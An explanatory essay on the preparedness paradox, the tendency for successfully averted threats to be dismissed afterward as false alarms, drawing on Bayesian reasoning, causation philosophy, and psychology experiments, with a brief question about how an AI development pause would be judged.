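# The preparedness paradox: when averted threats are called false alarms

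## What the preparedness paradox is

The preparedness paradox is the tendency for successful prevention to make the prevented threat look exaggerated afterward. People learn of a danger, spend money or give something up to prevent it, and then suffer little or no harm. Later, people cite the lack of harm as evidence that the danger was never serious. The term is used mainly in emergency management and public health, but the pattern can arise wherever prevention succeeds.

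In *The Black Swan*, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) illustrates every part of the paradox with a thought experiment. A legislator pushes through a law requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every airliner from September 10, 2001, and this prevents the next day's hijackings. The doors are expensive for the already struggling airlines and a nuisance to crews. The legislator gets no statue, and Taleb thinks the public, with the pilots' help, might well vote him out for wasting resources on something superfluous, and that he would die believing he had done nothing useful.

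So the legislator knows no more than the voters about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had taken the preventive action. Readers can tell that he saved thousands of lives only because they know what happened in the actual world, where nobody passed the law. Taleb can stipulate the counterfactual, but people arguing about a real precaution have to work it out from evidence, which they often don't try to do.

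### Why an averted threat looks like a false alarm

Any such episode can be sorted by asking whether serious harm would have come had nobody acted, and whether anybody did act.

| | Somebody acts | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat is real** | Averted threat: no disaster | Disaster |
| **The threat is not real** | False alarm met with action: no disaster | False alarm ignored: no disaster |

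An averted threat is a danger that would have caused serious harm if nobody had acted, but did not because somebody did. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. When people respond to the warning, both lead to a quiet outcome, a period in which the predicted disaster does not occur. Someone who knows only that experts gave a warning, people acted on it and no disaster came cannot tell whether the episode was an averted threat or a false alarm. The preparedness paradox leads people to conclude that it was a false alarm anyway. Recasting is the later judgement that an averted threat was a false alarm.

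The table also shows that the absence of a disaster is no better evidence that precautions worked than that they were unnecessary. An official who has spent heavily against a threat that was never real sees the same calm as one who has prevented a catastrophe, and has every reason to claim credit for it. The table is a simplification, since precautions can partly work and a real danger can pass by luck.

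Some precautions cause no confusion about whether the threat was real. Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, described one in the NPR interview *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which she said killed 250,000 people, the affected countries taught coastal residents to run for high ground when the sea draws back. Some years later, another large undersea earthquake set off the alarms. People ran, but no tsunami came, and anyone who went to the beach could see that the alarm had been false. Running uphill doesn't stop a wave, so a real tsunami would still have wrecked the empty buildings and shown what people had escaped.

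When a precaution stops the hazard itself, it also removes the evidence that people needed protection. If a locked cockpit door prevents a hijacking, there is no wreckage to inspect, and when health officials stop an outbreak at a dozen cases, nobody sees how far it would have spread.

Most averted threats have no comparable case to show what might have happened without precautions, but occasionally one exists. In the same interview, Kayyem contrasted two nuclear plants on the same Japanese coast that were hit by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Onagawa was nearer the epicentre and was hit harder, but its builders and staff had prepared for such an event and could shut it down safely, while Fukushima melted down. The plants surely differed in other ways too, but Fukushima's meltdown makes it hard to call Onagawa's precautions needless.

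Epidemics add a further complication, because successful control can make a dangerous disease less visible in everyday life than a mild one. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Mechanics of Pandemics*. If a disease puts a large share of the people it infects into intensive care, and intensive-care beds are few, hospitals will fail even at a low level of infection. Controls therefore have to hold infections below that level, where most people know nobody who is ill. A common cold is mild enough that no government suppresses it, so everybody knows somebody who has one.

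Contreras and colleagues offer this as a principle and did not measure the size of the effect, but their reasoning is sound up to a point. They overstate it when they call not knowing anyone ill a "strong indicator of successful pandemic control," because it would be an equally good indicator that the disease was never going to spread. It is a sign of success only to someone who already has other grounds for thinking the disease severe and contagious, such as what it did in a place that acted late.

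### Three claims that disputes run together

People who argue over whether a response was an overreaction are usually arguing at once about whether the threat was real, whether the response prevented the harm, and whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the next.

People tend to respond to a serious threat with several measures at once, and some of those measures may do little to avert it. In an example from Contreras and colleagues, closing schools during an epidemic already keeps many parents at home, so adding a work-from-home order changes less than the order would have alone. Even though the epidemic would have been severe if nobody had acted, it doesn't follow that the work-from-home order stopped it.

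A version of this doubt applies even to Taleb's example of the cockpit-door law. He writes that the law would certainly have prevented the attacks of September 11, but elsewhere in the same prologue he allows that, with the planes secured, something else might have happened instead. Attackers who can't get into a cockpit can look for another way to attack. So although the law would have stopped that plot, it is much harder to say how much harm it would have prevented in total.

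When only some of the claims hold, the one that fails is most often that the response was worth its cost. Suppose a river is about to flood a row of storage sheds and ruin $200,000 worth of goods. The town spends $1 million on a temporary barrier, which holds when the water rises and keeps the goods dry. The threat was real and the barrier worked, but the town is $800,000 poorer than if it had let the sheds flood. A resident who calls the barrier an overreaction and a neighbour who points to the high-water mark can argue for years, because the first is right about the money and the second is right about the flood.

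In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) recalled a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Coronary heart disease was a real threat, and Rose's account implies that the drug saved some people from it. But the drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused fatal complications in only about one per thousand people a year. When most of the people who take a preventive drug would have stayed well without it, even a very small risk from the drug can outweigh its benefit.

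The resources a precaution uses matter even when lives are at stake. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Prevention*, an article on health policy, points out that no society could pay for every programme that might prevent some disease, so societies have to ration doctors' hours, drugs and patients' time among them. It adds that the most effective programmes generally came first. If that is right, the case for the next precaution will often be weaker than the case for the previous one, even when the threat is real.

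Whether a response was worthwhile also depends on when one judges it. In hindsight, running from the beach achieved nothing, because there was no wave. Given what anyone could have known at the time, it was still the right thing to do, since a frightening afternoon was a small burden compared with the chance of another tsunami like the one in 2004. Kayyem counts it as a success on those grounds, because many fewer people would have died had the wave come. "False alarm" therefore describes what happened and need not be a criticism of whoever raised the alarm. Critics have to show that heeding a warning was foolish, not only that the warning was false, and even when the threat was real, defenders still have to explain what the response achieved and what burdens it imposed.

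### Where the term comes from

The phrase is older than its present meaning. The record of a 1949 congressional hearing on a proposed toll crossing of San Francisco Bay attributes it to General Omar Bradley, then the US Army's chief of staff. Bradley's paradox was about budgets. A country that spends more on its military than it can afford may bankrupt itself, while one that spends less may find its army unready. His paradox did not concern how people judge a threat after it has passed. Other writers occasionally used the phrase for other puzzles over the following decades.

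Meanwhile, the idea was circulating under other names. In *The paradox of prevention*, Simon Chapman (2001) observed that patients send their doctors gifts and long letters of thanks, but nobody wakes up and thanks a road safety committee for not having been killed the day before. Taleb called his version of the complaint a new kind of ingratitude. Ingratitude is milder than recasting, though, because a driver may never thank the road safety committee and still believe that roads are dangerous. Recasting changes what people think about the danger, so it can change what they will agree to next time.

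The term's current sense spread during COVID-19, when critics in places with few deaths cited the low toll as evidence against the restrictions. Kayyem's 2022 book *The Devil Never Sleeps* then brought it to a wide audience. She told NPR that better preparation means less destruction, after which everyone wonders what the preparation was for, and "you never can win." She said her best example was Y2K, the fear that computers would mishandle the change of date to the year 2000. Her wording covers partial as well as complete successes. If a storm kills ten people when it might have killed a thousand without preparation, people may think a year later that it was never going to kill more than ten.

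### Three neighbouring ideas

The preparedness paradox is most often confused with the prevention paradox, a term Rose introduced in 1981. Contreras and colleagues, like others, use Rose's term for the mistake of reading a lack of illness as a sign of overreaction. Rose, however, meant that a measure which "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual." His examples include immunization and seat belts.

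The effect is arithmetical, as Rose illustrated with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per thousand births, against 13.1 per thousand for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger women had 78% of all the babies, so they had 51% of the affected ones, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%. When most cases come from the many people at low risk, a programme can prevent most cases only by including those people, nearly all of whom would have been fine without it.

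Rose's paradox doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. A driver is correct to think that wearing a seat belt today will almost certainly make no difference to him. The preparedness paradox is an error, such as concluding from a fall in road deaths after seat belts came in that crashes were never very dangerous. The two paradoxes overlap in Rose's remark that grateful patients are few in preventive medicine, because success there is "marked by a non-event."

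A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people believed it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), but discussed it only in a footnote because his subject was the opposite case, a prediction that comes true because people believed it. His main example is a sound bank in 1932 that becomes insolvent because depositors hear a rumour that it already is and rush to withdraw their money. A warning is self-defeating when it prompts people to remove the danger. Both effects can occur only when the people who hear a forecast can affect the outcome, and Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

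Every averted threat that began with a public warning involves a self-defeating prophecy of this kind. The preparedness paradox can follow, when people look back at the failed prediction and wrongly conclude that the warning was a false alarm. This doesn't always happen. A town may recognise that its sandbags prevented the flood it was warned about, and thank the forecaster. Merton described the corresponding error for his own case, in which a rumour of collapse ruins a sound bank. He wrote that the prophet of the collapse will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. With an averted threat, the prophet's critics cite the course of events as proof that the prophet was wrong, and they also leave out the effect of the prophecy.

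The levee effect, finally, is about how people behave while they are protected. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people come to think of the land behind it as safe and build houses there. A flood that tops the levee then does far more damage. Something similar seems to have happened in 2021. According to Contreras and colleagues, some vaccinated people went back to pre-pandemic levels of contact, which offset part of the vaccines' effect on transmission.

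*Perception of the threat of War in Israel* raises the same possibility for Iron Dome, the country's missile defence system. It suggests that the system may have reassured Israelis and left them less inclined to see rockets as a personal risk, and it reports that people who disregarded safety instructions were killed or injured in the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014. The evidence for a levee effect here is thin. Iron Dome entered service only in 2011, so it can't account for the casualties of 2009, and the study also mentions habituation.

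The levee effect and the preparedness paradox both begin with a hazard that people have stopped noticing, but they involve nearly opposite beliefs. A family that builds behind a levee trusts it too much, while a taxpayer who has never seen a flood and wants to stop paying for the levee trusts it too little or has forgotten what it is for.

### The question about AI

An AI pause is a voluntary or imposed halt to developing AI systems more capable than existing ones. Like the cockpit door, it would act on the hazard itself, because nobody would have built the systems whose danger was in dispute. If a pause took place and no catastrophe occurred, would that discredit the people who had called for it and weaken support for continuing it, even if the danger had been real?

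## What the absence of a disaster can and cannot show

If a pause in AI development passes without a disaster, whether that should discredit the pause's advocates depends partly on how much the absence of a disaster can show about any threat. It shows very little when precautions were effective, as a short calculation demonstrates.

Let *a* be the probability, judged beforehand, that the threat is real. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if the threat is real and nobody acts, and let *e* be the share of that chance which prevention removes. If the threat is not real, no disaster comes whatever anyone does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the threat was real after a quiet outcome:

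*a*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) / (1 − *ap*(1 − *e*))

The probability that a threat was real, given that no disaster came, is the probability that the threat is real and no disaster comes, divided by the probability that no disaster comes for any reason.

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *p* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9. Of 1,000 such warnings, 500 concern real threats, and 300 of those would end in disaster if nobody acted. Precautions prevent 90% of those disasters, leaving 30 disasters and 970 quiet outcomes. Real threats account for 470 of the 970, or about 48%. Someone who began at even odds should therefore barely change their estimate after a quiet outcome, because effective precautions make real threats and false alarms end in nearly the same way.

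An observer who forgets the precautions sets *e* to zero and assumes that 300 disasters were due. That would leave 700 quiet outcomes, of which 200, or about 29%, came from real threats. In this example, the preparedness paradox lowers the observer's estimate from 48% to 29%.

A critic can also reach 29% legitimately. Anyone with good grounds for thinking that the precautions were useless should set *e* to zero, and anyone who thinks they removed half the risk should end at 41%. The error is to set *e* to zero without arguing that the precautions were useless.

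Precautions prevented a disaster less often than the 48% might suggest. Of the 470 real threats that ended quietly, 200 would have passed by luck even if nobody had acted. Precautions stopped a disaster in the other 270, or 28% of all quiet outcomes. On these figures, an official who announces "we prevented a catastrophe" is probably wrong, even though the threat was about as likely as not to be real and the precautions may well have been worth taking.

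Timing matters too, because *p* is the chance of disaster within the period that people have watched. A danger that is very likely to strike within a century might have only a 5% chance of striking this year. In that case, people who thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real should lower their estimate only to 49% after a quiet year without precautions.

### Places that took no precautions

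Suppose a second place faced the same threat, did nothing about it and also had no disaster. It had a 40% chance of escaping if the threat was real and was certain to escape if it was not. That outcome lowers the estimated probability that the threat was real from 48% to about 27%, provided the two places' luck was independent. Another such place would lower it to 13%. On these simplified assumptions, a disaster in the second place would instead have proved that the threat was real.

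Most of the evidence about whether a threat was real comes from comparing places that prepared with places that did not. Suppose a real threat has a 94% chance of passing without disaster in a protected place and a 40% chance in an unprotected one, while a false alarm always passes without disaster. The absence of a disaster in the protected place then barely helps distinguish a real threat from a false alarm, but its absence in the unprotected place is much stronger evidence of a false alarm. For Y2K, Italy and other countries that started their repairs late provide something close to this comparison.

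How far the estimate should fall then depends on whether the second place faced the same threat. If there is only an even chance that it did, the absence of a disaster there lowers the estimate to 40% rather than 27%. Places that skip a precaution are often those at the lowest risk.

Treatment can make a correct medical prediction look wrong. This is a problem for statisticians testing a formula that predicts how many people will fall ill without treatment, because doctors treat many of the people in the test. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured the effect by simulating patients of whom about a fifth would fall ill if untreated, along with a formula that predicted this correctly. They then gave half the patients a treatment that halved the odds of illness. The formula was still correct about the risk without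 treatment, but only 76 to 79% as many patients fell ill as it had predicted. When three quarters of the patients received a stronger treatment, the figure was 49%, and a researcher who didn't know about the treatment would have concluded that the formula predicted about twice the true risk.

Looking only at untreated patients can make an accurate warning look even more exaggerated than ignoring treatment does. In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, the number of untreated patients who fell ill matched the prediction when treatment was assigned at random. But in another run, treatment went mostly to high-risk patients, whose risk came partly from a strong factor missing from the researchers' data. The patients left untreated were therefore unusually safe, and only 39% as many of them fell ill as the formula predicted. Counting all patients, treated or not, gave 76%.

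### When prevention gets the credit for every quiet outcome

The preparedness paradox is meant to stop people from dismissing averted threats as false alarms, but it can also be used to defend alarms that really were false. If whoever raised an alarm can always explain a quiet outcome by saying "the precautions worked," then nothing that happens afterwards can count against the alarm. By the same reasoning, a man who claps his hands to keep elephants out of a London park could cite the absence of elephants as proof that clapping works.

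In *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Quinn, Connolly and colleagues (2025) make a version of this objection. All of them had criticised some part of the pandemic response at the time, and they write as its opponents. They object that governments justified restrictions with models of what would happen without them, and that later assessments mostly compared events with what models predicted without the restrictions. This worry is justified, whatever one thinks of their wider case. A model that exaggerates a danger will also exaggerate the benefit of acting against it, so it can't be used to establish both.

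The formula limits what defenders can claim, because no values of *p* and *e* can make the answer larger than *a*. Even if prevention is perfect, the estimate only stays at *a*. Someone who already knows that the threat was real may take the absence of a disaster as a reason to think the precautions worked, but that absence can never by itself make it more likely that the threat was real. A defender who becomes more certain of the danger because nothing happened is making as plain a mistake as a critic who forgets the precautions.

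Crediting prevention is legitimate when the claim has testable consequences. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* pooled studies of three formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and found that the formulas predicted more illness than occurred. One possible explanation was that they relied partly on data from the 1970s, before the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins arrived in 1987. If better treatment was the reason, the overprediction should have grown as treatment spread. The analysts expected this but could not confirm it statistically. For one of the formulas, they also found no difference between studies that excluded people already on treatment and studies that included them.

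These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because the studies rarely recorded who started taking drugs later. Still, this was a real test, since the results could have supported the explanation and didn't. The man in the park could also test his claim by staying at home for a month.

### If something else would have stopped it anyway

Even when a precaution clearly stopped a danger, it may have been unnecessary, because something else would have stopped the danger anyway. David Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2004) discusses an example that Michael McDermott published in 1995. A fielder catches a ball that was heading toward a window, but between the fielder and the window is a wall that would have stopped the ball. Did the fielder keep the window from breaking?

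Philosophers use the term preemptive prevention for cases like that of a fielder who catches a ball heading toward a window with a wall in front of it. One reason to say the catch protected the window is that something stopped the ball, and it can't have been the wall, because the ball never reached it. A reason to say it didn't is that the window was safe whatever the fielder did.

The natural test, whether the window would have broken without the catch, fails in other cases. Christopher Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while a second poisoner waits in reserve. The victim would have died anyway, yet the assassin still caused the death. If a backup doesn't excuse the assassin, it is hard to see why the fielder should lose credit because of a wall.

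Lewis concludes that both answers about the fielder are defensible. He adopts John Collins's suggestion that people's verdicts depend on how far-fetched they find the idea of the ball getting past the wall. In a related case from Ned Hall, a fighter pilot named Billy shoots down an enemy plane that was about to attack a bomber, and a second pilot, Hillary, would have shot it down if Billy had missed. Hillary could have missed more easily than the wall could have failed to stop the ball, which may be why crediting Billy comes more naturally than crediting the fielder.

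Collins's suggestion is more useful than a verdict for deciding on precautions, because people can estimate how reliable a backup is. In the earlier example, a precaution cut the risk from a real threat from 60% to 6%. Suppose an equally good and independent safeguard was already in place. The new precaution would then cut the risk from 6% to 0.6%, a tenth of the earlier reduction. A critic who called it unnecessary would be largely right, but that doesn't make the alarm false, because with neither safeguard the risk would still have been 60%. "It would have been fine anyway" can mean either that there was no danger or that somebody else would have dealt with it.

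*Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* reports simulations of whether people's own caution could have ended the country's COVID-19 waves of 2021 without official restrictions. In the simulations, voluntary caution at the level people actually showed was not enough, and neither were the restrictions alone, so by this account Germany needed both. But the simulation without restrictions had to extend the observed pattern of caution to conditions nobody lived through, and people might have become much more careful if they had seen hospitals overflow. The study includes a warning against taking its exact numbers at face value.

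### Other evidence about what would have happened

Where no good comparison exists, people can look for evidence in the repairs, simulations, small experiments, near misses and what the forecasters wrote beforehand.

Repair work sometimes uncovers evidence of the danger. If engineers reinforcing a bridge find a cracked beam, the crack proves that there was something to fix, even if the bridge never falls. It doesn't prove that the beam would have given way, or that its failure would have brought down the bridge before anyone noticed. A long list of repaired faults is therefore weaker evidence of an averted disaster than it seems, until somebody works out what the faults would have done.

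A world-avoided model simulates what would have happened without a preventive policy. The best-known examples concern the ozone layer. *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases*, a critical comment on a Canadian pandemic model, argues that forecasts can be tested but that nobody can show whether a scenario of "what could have happened" is right or wrong. This goes too far because, although nobody can rerun history, a modeller can test the same model on the years before the policy began.

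Researchers did so in the Indian state of Bihar, where a pilot programme in one district intensified the control of visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, from January 2015. *Impact of intensified control on visceral leishmaniasis in a highly-endemic district* uses a model that had predicted earlier cases reasonably well to estimate how many would have occurred without the pilot. The results suggested that the pilot had averted about 352 cases, or 31% of that number. The middle half of the simulations ranged from 234 to 477 averted cases, and in 2% of them the pilot increased cases. The estimate is believable, but it would be too high if something else had also begun to reduce the disease in 2015, because it would count that reduction as an effect of the pilot.

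In a contained experiment, researchers let the danger occur on a small scale where it can't spread. They might set a spare computer's clock forward to see whether it fails, or keep testing existing systems during an AI pause. If the harm appears, the experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but not how far the harm would have spread outside the laboratory. If no harm appears, the result covers only the conditions the researchers tested.

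A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. Near misses show that the hazard does arise, which a quiet outcome cannot show. Estimating the risk from them requires knowing how likely each one was to end in disaster, and people usually disagree about that. If ten near misses each had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster was 65%. If each had a one in a thousand chance, it was 1%. When a safeguard prevented the disaster, people who feel reassured can cite the near miss as readily as people who feel alarmed.

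Stating predictions in advance keeps both sides from adjusting their story later. According to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, a Swedish team predicted in the spring of 2020 that COVID-19 would kill 96,000 people in Sweden by July 1. The recorded toll at the end of that week was 5,689, and by February 2022 it had reached only 15,883. Precautions may explain part of the gap. But to explain all of it, they would have to have prevented 94% of the predicted deaths by July, in a country known for comparatively light restrictions. Because the forecast gave a number and a date, people can calculate how many deaths precautions would have to have prevented and judge whether that is plausible.

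Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a warning, because the warning may have been a self-defeating prophecy, one that prompted the actions that kept it from coming true. *Performative paternalism* raises this problem for pandemic models. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine: a model may be doing good even if it gets worse at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones once doctors start using it.

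*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommends wording predictions conditionally, in the form "if no action is taken, then ...". This is fairer to the forecaster because action no longer falsifies the prediction, but it also makes the prediction untestable wherever people act. A forecaster who wants to be accountable should also predict something that critics can check, such as how fast infections will grow in the week before restrictions begin.

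### Threats that leave no observers

Some disasters would kill everybody who could learn from them. In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, Grace Kind (2025) imagines two civilizations that face asteroid strikes. One invests heavily in finding and deflecting asteroids, and judges its strategy a success. The other does nothing, and also judges its strategy a success as long as no asteroid hits. If one does hit, nobody survives to see that the strategy failed. Kind concludes that failing to prepare makes a risk look smaller than it is, and that people should be highly sceptical of neglectful strategies towards threats to human survival.

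A civilization that deflects asteroids can show what it prevented more easily than most people who avert a threat, because its astronomers track each asteroid beforehand and can calculate where it would have landed.

The argument about the neglectful civilization is half right. Suppose 1,000 civilizations ignore a warning, with the same figures as before. The disaster destroys 300 of them, and all 700 survivors report that ignoring the warning worked. Their reports are worthless for judging the strategy, because they leave out the 300 failures. But the threat was real for only 200 of the 700 survivors, or 29%, which is what the formula gives when nobody acts. A survivor is therefore right to lower its estimate of the threat from 50% to 29%.

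Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of this problem. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented their own existence, because no one can find such a catastrophe in their own past. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will typically find eruptions in about one in eleven past periods, so the true rate is 5.5 times what their history suggests.

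In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) replies that this gets the inference backwards. If the true rate were one in two, survivors would see eruptions in about one period in eleven, but there would hardly ever be survivors. The chance of lasting twenty periods would be about six in a million, compared with 18 in a hundred if the true rate were one in eleven. People who have lasted a long time and find eruptions in one period in eleven should therefore believe that the true rate is close to that.

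Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. Unlike an Earthling, she could have seen life on Earth end. He argues that the two should still draw the same conclusion from the history they both know, because what matters is the evidence people have, not the evidence they might have had. His argument depends, as he acknowledges, on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world, but it is persuasive for hazards with a long record.

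Surviving a new danger is weak evidence of safety because little time has passed. When a flood or epidemic harms a place that did nothing to prepare, the damage there can settle whether the warning was justified. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to make that comparison. The only outcome people can observe is survival, which can lower the estimated risk or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it. The case for taking such a threat seriously has to rest on near misses, experiments and other evidence that people can gather beforehand.

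## How people judge prevented harm and those who warned of it

In the earlier example, someone who forgot about the precautions would estimate a 29% chance that the threat was real, when the right answer was 48%. Very few experiments have tested whether people make this mistake. Many more have studied related mistakes, some of which would help a person who had prevented a disaster.

### Judging decisions by their results

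Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of how well the person decided. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates a list of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation. The students rated that decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. They gave it 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds and could learn nothing more about the physician's reasoning from the outcome. Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said that outcomes shouldn't count, though all seven had shown the bias.

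Each student in the original study saw both versions of the case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 online participants only one version. The gap between ratings of decisions that succeeded and decisions that failed was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should be ignored.

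Outcome bias alone should make a successful precaution look good. If an official has a dam repaired, and the dam holds and nobody drowns, that is a good result. People who then think worse of the official must be comparing that result with what they believe would have happened without the repairs.

Baron and Hershey used gambles to test the effect of such comparisons. Forty students judged cases such as that of a man who chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all such cases, the students rated a choice about 5 points higher when the rejected option would have turned out worse. This effect was half as large as the effect of actually winning or not winning money.

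With a precaution, the rejected option is doing nothing. People should therefore be inclined to overpraise repairs to a dam if they believe that doing nothing would have led to a flood, and to condemn them if they believe the dam would have held anyway. Baron and Hershey could tell their students what the rejected gamble would have paid, but the residents below a repaired dam have to judge for themselves what would have happened without the repairs.

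Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome had been likely all along, may influence how people judge prevented harm. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, found that people who had learned how an event ended judged that ending more probable. By Baron and Hershey's account, people who knew the outcome had to say what probability they would have given it without knowing it, and they gave higher figures than people who did not know it.

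Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. After one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025) described the replicability of the 1975 experiment as low. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the general tendency is better supported than the result of that experiment.

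Even a strong hindsight bias would explain only part of the preparedness paradox. When a cracked dam holds after engineers repair it, hindsight may persuade residents that the repaired dam was always going to hold, which is probably true. They are mistaken only if they then ignore the repairs and conclude that the dam would have held without them.

### Direct tests

Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz (2021) came closest to testing the paradox itself in *If it works we didn't need it*. They found no earlier research on how ordinary people decide that something was an overreaction. They asked Americans online about two invented cases. In one, a town repairs a dam that might fail, though the work is very expensive and displaces half the residents. In the other, a power company cuts off electricity during the hottest weeks of the year to avoid starting wildfires. Participants rated each measure from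 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction"), once before they knew what happened and again afterwards.

Kominsky and colleagues conclude that a successful intervention tends to look like an overreaction. In the second of their three experiments, 321 participants gave measures that succeeded an average rating of 56.9, on the overreaction side of the midpoint, and measures that failed an average of 42.0.

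The ratings people gave before learning the outcome suggest a different interpretation. They averaged 58.4 when the risk was high and 71.1 when it was low, or about 65 overall. Because people were randomly assigned to read about a success, that group presumably also started near 65, and learning that the measure had worked lowered its average by about eight points. These people had thought the measures excessive from the start, and success only partly changed their minds.

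The third experiment had similar results. All 481 participants read that the risk was high, and those who then learned that the measure had worked moved 4.2 points away from "overreaction." Only those who read that no disaster would have occurred without the measure moved toward "overreaction," by 4.8 points. The believability of this alternative made no detectable difference, even though in one version Poseidon stops the dam from breaking. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting differences of a few points.

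In the first experiment, with 320 participants, ratings came closer to "appropriate" when the story explained how the measure had stopped the disaster, although they stayed above 50. Contreras and colleagues describe the paradox as structurally inevitable and say that only communication can resolve it, by presenting the lack of illness as a sign of success. The first experiment gives some support to this remedy but less to the claim of inevitability, because success on its own made people somewhat less critical.

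These experiments have serious limits. Kominsky and colleagues excluded 32% of the people who took the first experiment and 49% of those who took the second, mostly for failing questions about what they had read, so the results come from unusually attentive readers. The researchers also never varied how burdensome the measures were. A participant who rates a project that uproots half a town at 60 may fully accept that the dam was dangerous but think the burden on the town was too great.

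Kominsky and colleagues started from a remark that Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, made in March 2020: "If it looks like you're overreacting, you're probably doing the right thing." They think he was largely correct about how people would react. But the remark is dangerous as advice to officials, because a response to a false alarm also looks like an overreaction.

If people's verdicts depend on what they think would have happened otherwise, whoever shapes that belief has a good deal of influence. In *Calculated Comparisons*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) showed 240 people a graph of a new virus in five places. Hawaii adopted a policy on the fifth day, and its cases immediately began to fall. The other four places did nothing, and cases kept rising in two and fell in two. Half the participants read that the virus probably behaved similarly in all US states, and the other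 half read that it probably behaved similarly on all islands. This directed them to compare Hawaii with one pair or the other.

All participants saw the same fall in cases in Hawaii, but they were more willing to credit the policy when the relevant comparison was with places where cases had kept rising. In a second study, Amemiya and colleagues asked another 240 people to argue for or against such a policy, and the participants picked the comparison that supported their side. Places that took no precautions offer some of the best evidence about whether a threat was real, but it is easy to choose them selectively.

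### Learning from losses that never happened

The best evidence that people undervalue prevention comes from a hurricane game. In *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, Meyer (2012) gave 203 students and staff at an American university a house worth 50,000 "Pentonian dollars" on the coast of an imaginary country. They played three seasons of 10 to 14 storms each. As each storm formed, they could board up the house, which protected up to half its value for at most $500, or evacuate, which protected all of it for $2,500. Protection lasted for one storm. Three players, chosen at random, could win up to $50 in real money, depending on how much wealth they had kept.

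Full protection cost 5% of the house's value, so it was worth buying against most storms that came close. In the first season, players bought it on only 33% of the occasions when they should have. By the third season, this had risen to 50%, but their combined spending and losses were still nearly three times what the best strategy would have cost.

After every storm, a screen showed the players, in dollars, how much damage they had suffered and how much they would have suffered without protection. Hardly anyone has that second figure in real life. Players bought more protection after storms that had cost them money, but the amount that protection had saved them had no detectable effect on what they bought next. They cut back as much after a storm that struck a protected house as after one that posed no threat.

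Meyer also gives a simple model of how a habit like this would work over many years. Suppose a homeowner decides each year whether to put up storm shutters. The probability of doing so in year *t* is

*P*ₜ = *αP*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*ₜ₋₁

where *α* measures how strongly people stick to last year's behaviour and *x* measures how strongly last year's events reminded them of the danger. A storm gives *x* a value of 1. In a year without one, people have only their imagination to go on, and *x* is lower.

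In Meyer's example, *α* is 0.6, storms come one year in five, and imagining a storm has a fifth of the effect of experiencing one. A homeowner who has a 50% chance of putting up shutters this year will have a 70% chance next year if a storm comes. Without a storm, the chance falls to 38%, then to 31% after a second quiet year. In the long run, homeowners put up shutters in 36% of years, even though doing so every year would save them money.

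This version of the model optimistically counts a storm as a full reminder even when the shutters prevent all the damage. The players in the game did not behave that way. If homeowners treat a storm that their shutters stopped like a quiet year, the long-run figure drops from 36% to 31%. On these numbers, successful prevention adds only a little to the neglect, most of which comes from years with nothing to prevent, so some of what people blame on the preparedness paradox may be ordinary forgetting.

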